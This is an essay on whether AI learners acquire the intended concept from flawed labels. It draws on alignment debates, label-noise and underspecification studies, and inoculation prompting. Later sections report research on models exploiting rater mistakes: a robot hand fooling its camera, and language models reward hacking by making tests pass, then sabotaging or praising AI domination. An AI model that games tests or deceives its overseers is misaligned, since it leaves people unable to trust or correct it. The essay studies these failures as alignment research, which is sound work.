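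One rival to the intended concept is the labelling procedure itself, which fits the labels best of all. Suppose a learner looks for the shortest description of its labels, counting both the concept and a list of the labels that the concept gets wrong. If the natural concept disagrees with 10% of the labels, the list takes about 0.47 bits per label. If a model of the labelling procedure predicts every label but takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, it becomes the shorter option after about 2,100 labels. The learner may therefore choose the natural concept when it has a few imperfect labels, but it favours the procedure once it has many labels with the same systematic errors. Wentworth recognised this danger and suggested using labels good enough to point to the right concept but too noisy for the system to gain by modelling how people produced them. One commenter replied that this amounts to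 solving the problem of the two reporters, which probably takes more than the right amount of noise.

There is some evidence that learners converge. Davis, in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), mentions two sets of word representations, word2vec and FastText, which different teams built with different programs and data. The numbers for each word look unrelated, but if one describes every word by its similarity to a few shared reference words, the two sets look almost the same. But Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), found that networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture than on shape, while people mostly relied on shape. This need not count heavily against convergence, since the networks learned from still photographs and people learn from a moving, three-dimensional world.

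In a discussion of whether "tree" includes logs, Wentworth offered a test for whether a word names a real pattern. If people can learn general facts about trees by examining a few, and some of these facts also hold for logs, then logs belong at least partly to the pattern. His critic replied that a model could just as well use two related concepts and choose between them by context, and that different learners may draw different boundaries when data is limited. Wentworth answered that a model with two separate concepts would predict worse because it could not apply what it learned from logs to saplings.

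By this test, "laptop" and "notebook" are one concept, because nearly everything we learn about laptops also holds for notebooks. "Harmful" is a harder case. Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70%, and later 85% or more, that the hypothesis holds and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less sure about human values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures.

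### Both positions applied to "sunglass"

ImageNet's "sunglass" class is a useful test because its definition, photographs and neighbouring class each suggest a different concept. The table compares three concepts a model might learn from the class.

| Concept | Fits the "sunglass" photographs | Separates them from "sunglasses" | Matches WordNet's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lens for lighting fires | No | No | Yes |
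| Dark glasses | Yes | No | No |
| Incidental features of the pictures in one class | Partly | Partly | No |

Yudkowsky's argument correctly predicts that the labels will not convey the definition. But the lens does not fit the labelled examples, whereas the human smile was one of many concepts that did. A learner with the best possible bias would therefore reject the lens.

This example also supports the natural abstraction hypothesis in one respect. "Dark glasses" is an obvious pattern in the world, and a model with general knowledge of the world would learn it from a handful of these photographs. If someone merged the two classes, the result would be a good category, and a few wrong labels would hardly matter. But as long as the classes are separate, only the third concept helps to tell them apart, and it describes how the two sets of photographs came about. Wentworth warned about this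 outcome, in which the learner models the data collection.

Pet ferrets present a different problem, because the labels quickly and reliably pick out the wrong concept. Domestic ferrets and black-footed ferrets are both real patterns, and a well-informed model would probably have a concept for each. Natural abstractions can reduce the number of candidate concepts, but the choice among them still depends on the examples, so a systematic error in the examples can lead to a sensible concept that the designer did not intend.

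A model that knows the language can also use the class name, as OpenCLIP did once researchers renamed the "canoe" class. The name "sunglass" would probably lead such a model to dark glasses, as the photographs do.

### What do the noise experiments show?

Davis's essay is a dialogue between Simplicia, who thinks current training methods may work, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. Simplicia brings up the networks that learned to read digits despite twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings would not also cause a small loss of performance "rather than ... death".

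Wentworth answered in the comments with item 20 of *AGI Ruin*. Turner disagreed, pointing out that networks had tolerated noise even when it favoured particular wrong labels, and that in the weak-to-strong experiments, larger students kept improving with labels from the same weak supervisor. He thought these results showed that labelling mistakes were not an obvious route to catastrophe, though he did not deny that they would cause some failures.

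Wentworth replied that in the noise experiments the correct label was always at least as common as any other. When the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, as one would expect if the network's top answer were equally likely to be either label. Item 20 covers cases where the label people choose most often is wrong. Turner thought that Yudkowsky's argument should also have predicted a noticeable decline in accuracy as the most common wrong label became more frequent, and that the absence of this decline counted against the argument.

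Wentworth has the better case on this point, because the mathematics of the loss predicts no such decline until the wrong label becomes more common than the right one. But his account doesn't explain one of the graphs, where, as one commenter pointed out, accuracy fell steadily even though the correct label was always the most common. Another commenter suggested that the networks had too little data to average out the noise, which fits the finding that tolerance of noise depended on having enough correct labels.

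They also disagreed about the weak-to-strong results. Wentworth made a rough estimate from the graphs for the language tasks, which are yes-or-no questions.

| Supervisor's answer | Share of questions | Student gives the same answer | Student is wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 6% of all questions |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% of all questions |

By this estimate, the student gets 34% of the questions wrong, and on 28% of all questions it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor. Wentworth concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main limit on the student's accuracy.

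Another commenter objected that the student would have got some of these questions wrong anyway. The same questions are hard for both models, and two models of similar size make much the same mistakes even when both learn from correct labels. If a student trained on correct labels would still miss 40% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong, that would account for 16 of the 28 points, and only the other 12 would be due to the supervisor's labels. The graphs Wentworth used do not include this comparison. The commenter thought the strongest reason for doubt came from other experiments in the study, where students copied errors that were easy to predict.

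Turner correctly observes that larger students copied fewer errors, but Burns and colleagues themselves cautioned that this may not hold for human errors. The classifiers that repeated rejected ImageNet labels on new photographs were learning human errors. Together, the experiments support the first three steps of item 20 where errors are common and predictable enough. They do not test the fourth step, because none of these models was searching for inputs or actions that its labellers would misjudge.

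Davis and Wentworth discuss two experiments that do involve such a search. In one, people trained a simulated robot hand by choosing the better of two video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to grasp the ball. In the other, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a language model learned to write summaries that a reward model would score highly, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. As the researchers weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell.

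Davis and Wentworth draw different lessons from these examples. Davis, writing as Simplicia, is reassured that a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text and is then changed only a little by rewards, whereas the robot hand learned everything from rewards. Wentworth, writing as Doomimir, argues that training on so much text makes human errors easier for a model to exploit. He is less worried about threats and bribes than about mistakes that raters never notice. If raters share a false belief, they will reward a model for repeating it, and developers who share that belief will see nothing to fix.

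### Models that score alike in testing

Even correct labels can leave open which concept a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed this with networks in practical use. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently once people use them.

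The paper introduces the idea with an epidemic. In a standard model, the early growth rate is the rate at which infected people infect others minus the rate at which they recover. If each infected person infects 0.5 others a day and recovers after five days on average, the growth rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If each infects 0.4 others a day and recovers after ten days on average, it is 0.4 − 0.1, also 0.3. Early case counts fit both versions equally well, but about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 40% in the second.

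D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On the ordinary test images, all were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy was about 20% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images did not indicate how well it would do on the pixelated ones. The team found similar differences in medical systems, including one that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Versions of this system performed about equally on images from familiar cameras but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

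Underspecification in D'Amour's sense differs from the problem with "sunglass". A pixelated school bus is still a school bus, so a test with pixelated images has right answers and shows which network is better. No such test exists for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", because nobody can say which class a new pair of dark glasses belongs to. More varied tests or training examples can address underspecification, but fixing an incoherent label set means deciding what the classes mean.

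More varied examples can work very well when designers know what to vary. Davis describes a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program still went right. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games corrected this. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have named this failure before seeing it. Designers can try again after a failure with pixelated images or misplaced coins. If a system were powerful enough to do serious harm on its first mistake, they would have to know in advance which concept it had learned, out of all those that fit the examples.

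### Changing what examples teach by stating a context

Language models can learn from a designer's written explanations as well as from labels, and an explanation can greatly change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. When asked afterwards about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes praised AI domination of humans or gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind. When the training requests instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant's code stayed the same, the resulting model gave almost no such answers.

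The flawed code fits both "write what the user needs" and "harm the user without saying so", but the stated purpose makes the second much less likely. Inoculation prompting uses this effect by adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used training data in which every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on this data teaches a model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was removed.

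The training loss may explain why. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The instruction then cuts the loss for the choice of language from 4.6 to 0.1, so changing the model's general tendency to write Spanish could reduce the loss only slightly further. The model still gives the capital letters a low probability, so training still teaches them. Tan and colleagues' follow-up experiments support this explanation.

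*Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), comes closer to the problem of misleading labels. In one experiment, a model learned to predict restaurant review ratings from data in which reviews that mentioned the atmosphere tended to have high ratings. In training, the researchers added an instruction to rate such reviews more highly. The model then relied less on mentions of the atmosphere when tested without the instruction, on reviews where those mentions no longer went with high ratings. They also found that the instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training worked best.

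The method also works in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, such as by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. Adding one line that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The reward was the same, but the model generalised much less from cheating to other kinds of harm.

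These results show that a model can learn different things from the same examples. But someone still needs to know what is wrong with the examples. They have to notice that high ratings go with mentions of the atmosphere before they can write an instruction about it, and raters who share a false belief will not think to warn the model about it. The unwanted behaviour can also return if someone later prompts the model to produce it.

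### Teaching the reasons

A designer who doesn't know which errors to expect can instead try to explain the intended concept. The Anthropic study *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. One test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it had a chance to misbehave.

| Training material | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases like those in the test | Better scores on the test, but not on separate audits |
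| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | Misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero |
| Documents about Anthropic's constitution, and stories of AIs behaving well | Also reduced misbehaviour |

We would expect the result in the first row if several concepts fit the training cases. A model can do well on a familiar type of dilemma by learning what to do in that type, and the loss doesn't reward learning anything broader. Giving advice is a different task from acting well, so the near-zero result in the second row can't come from memorising the right action for each test case. To give good advice, a model has to relate an action to the reasons for and against it, and those reasons also apply to its own choices.

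The comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations, because the advice and the matching cases also differed in subject and in who faced the choice. A lower rate of misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas is only indirect evidence of what a model would do when the stakes were real. Written reasons can also be ambiguous, as the disputes over model specifications showed.

An explanation also works only if the learner already understands its terms. Given the sentence "a sunglass is a convex lens for lighting fires", a multimodal language model would identify nearly every photograph in the "sunglass" class as mislabelled. A classifier trained from scratch on numbered classes cannot use that sentence.
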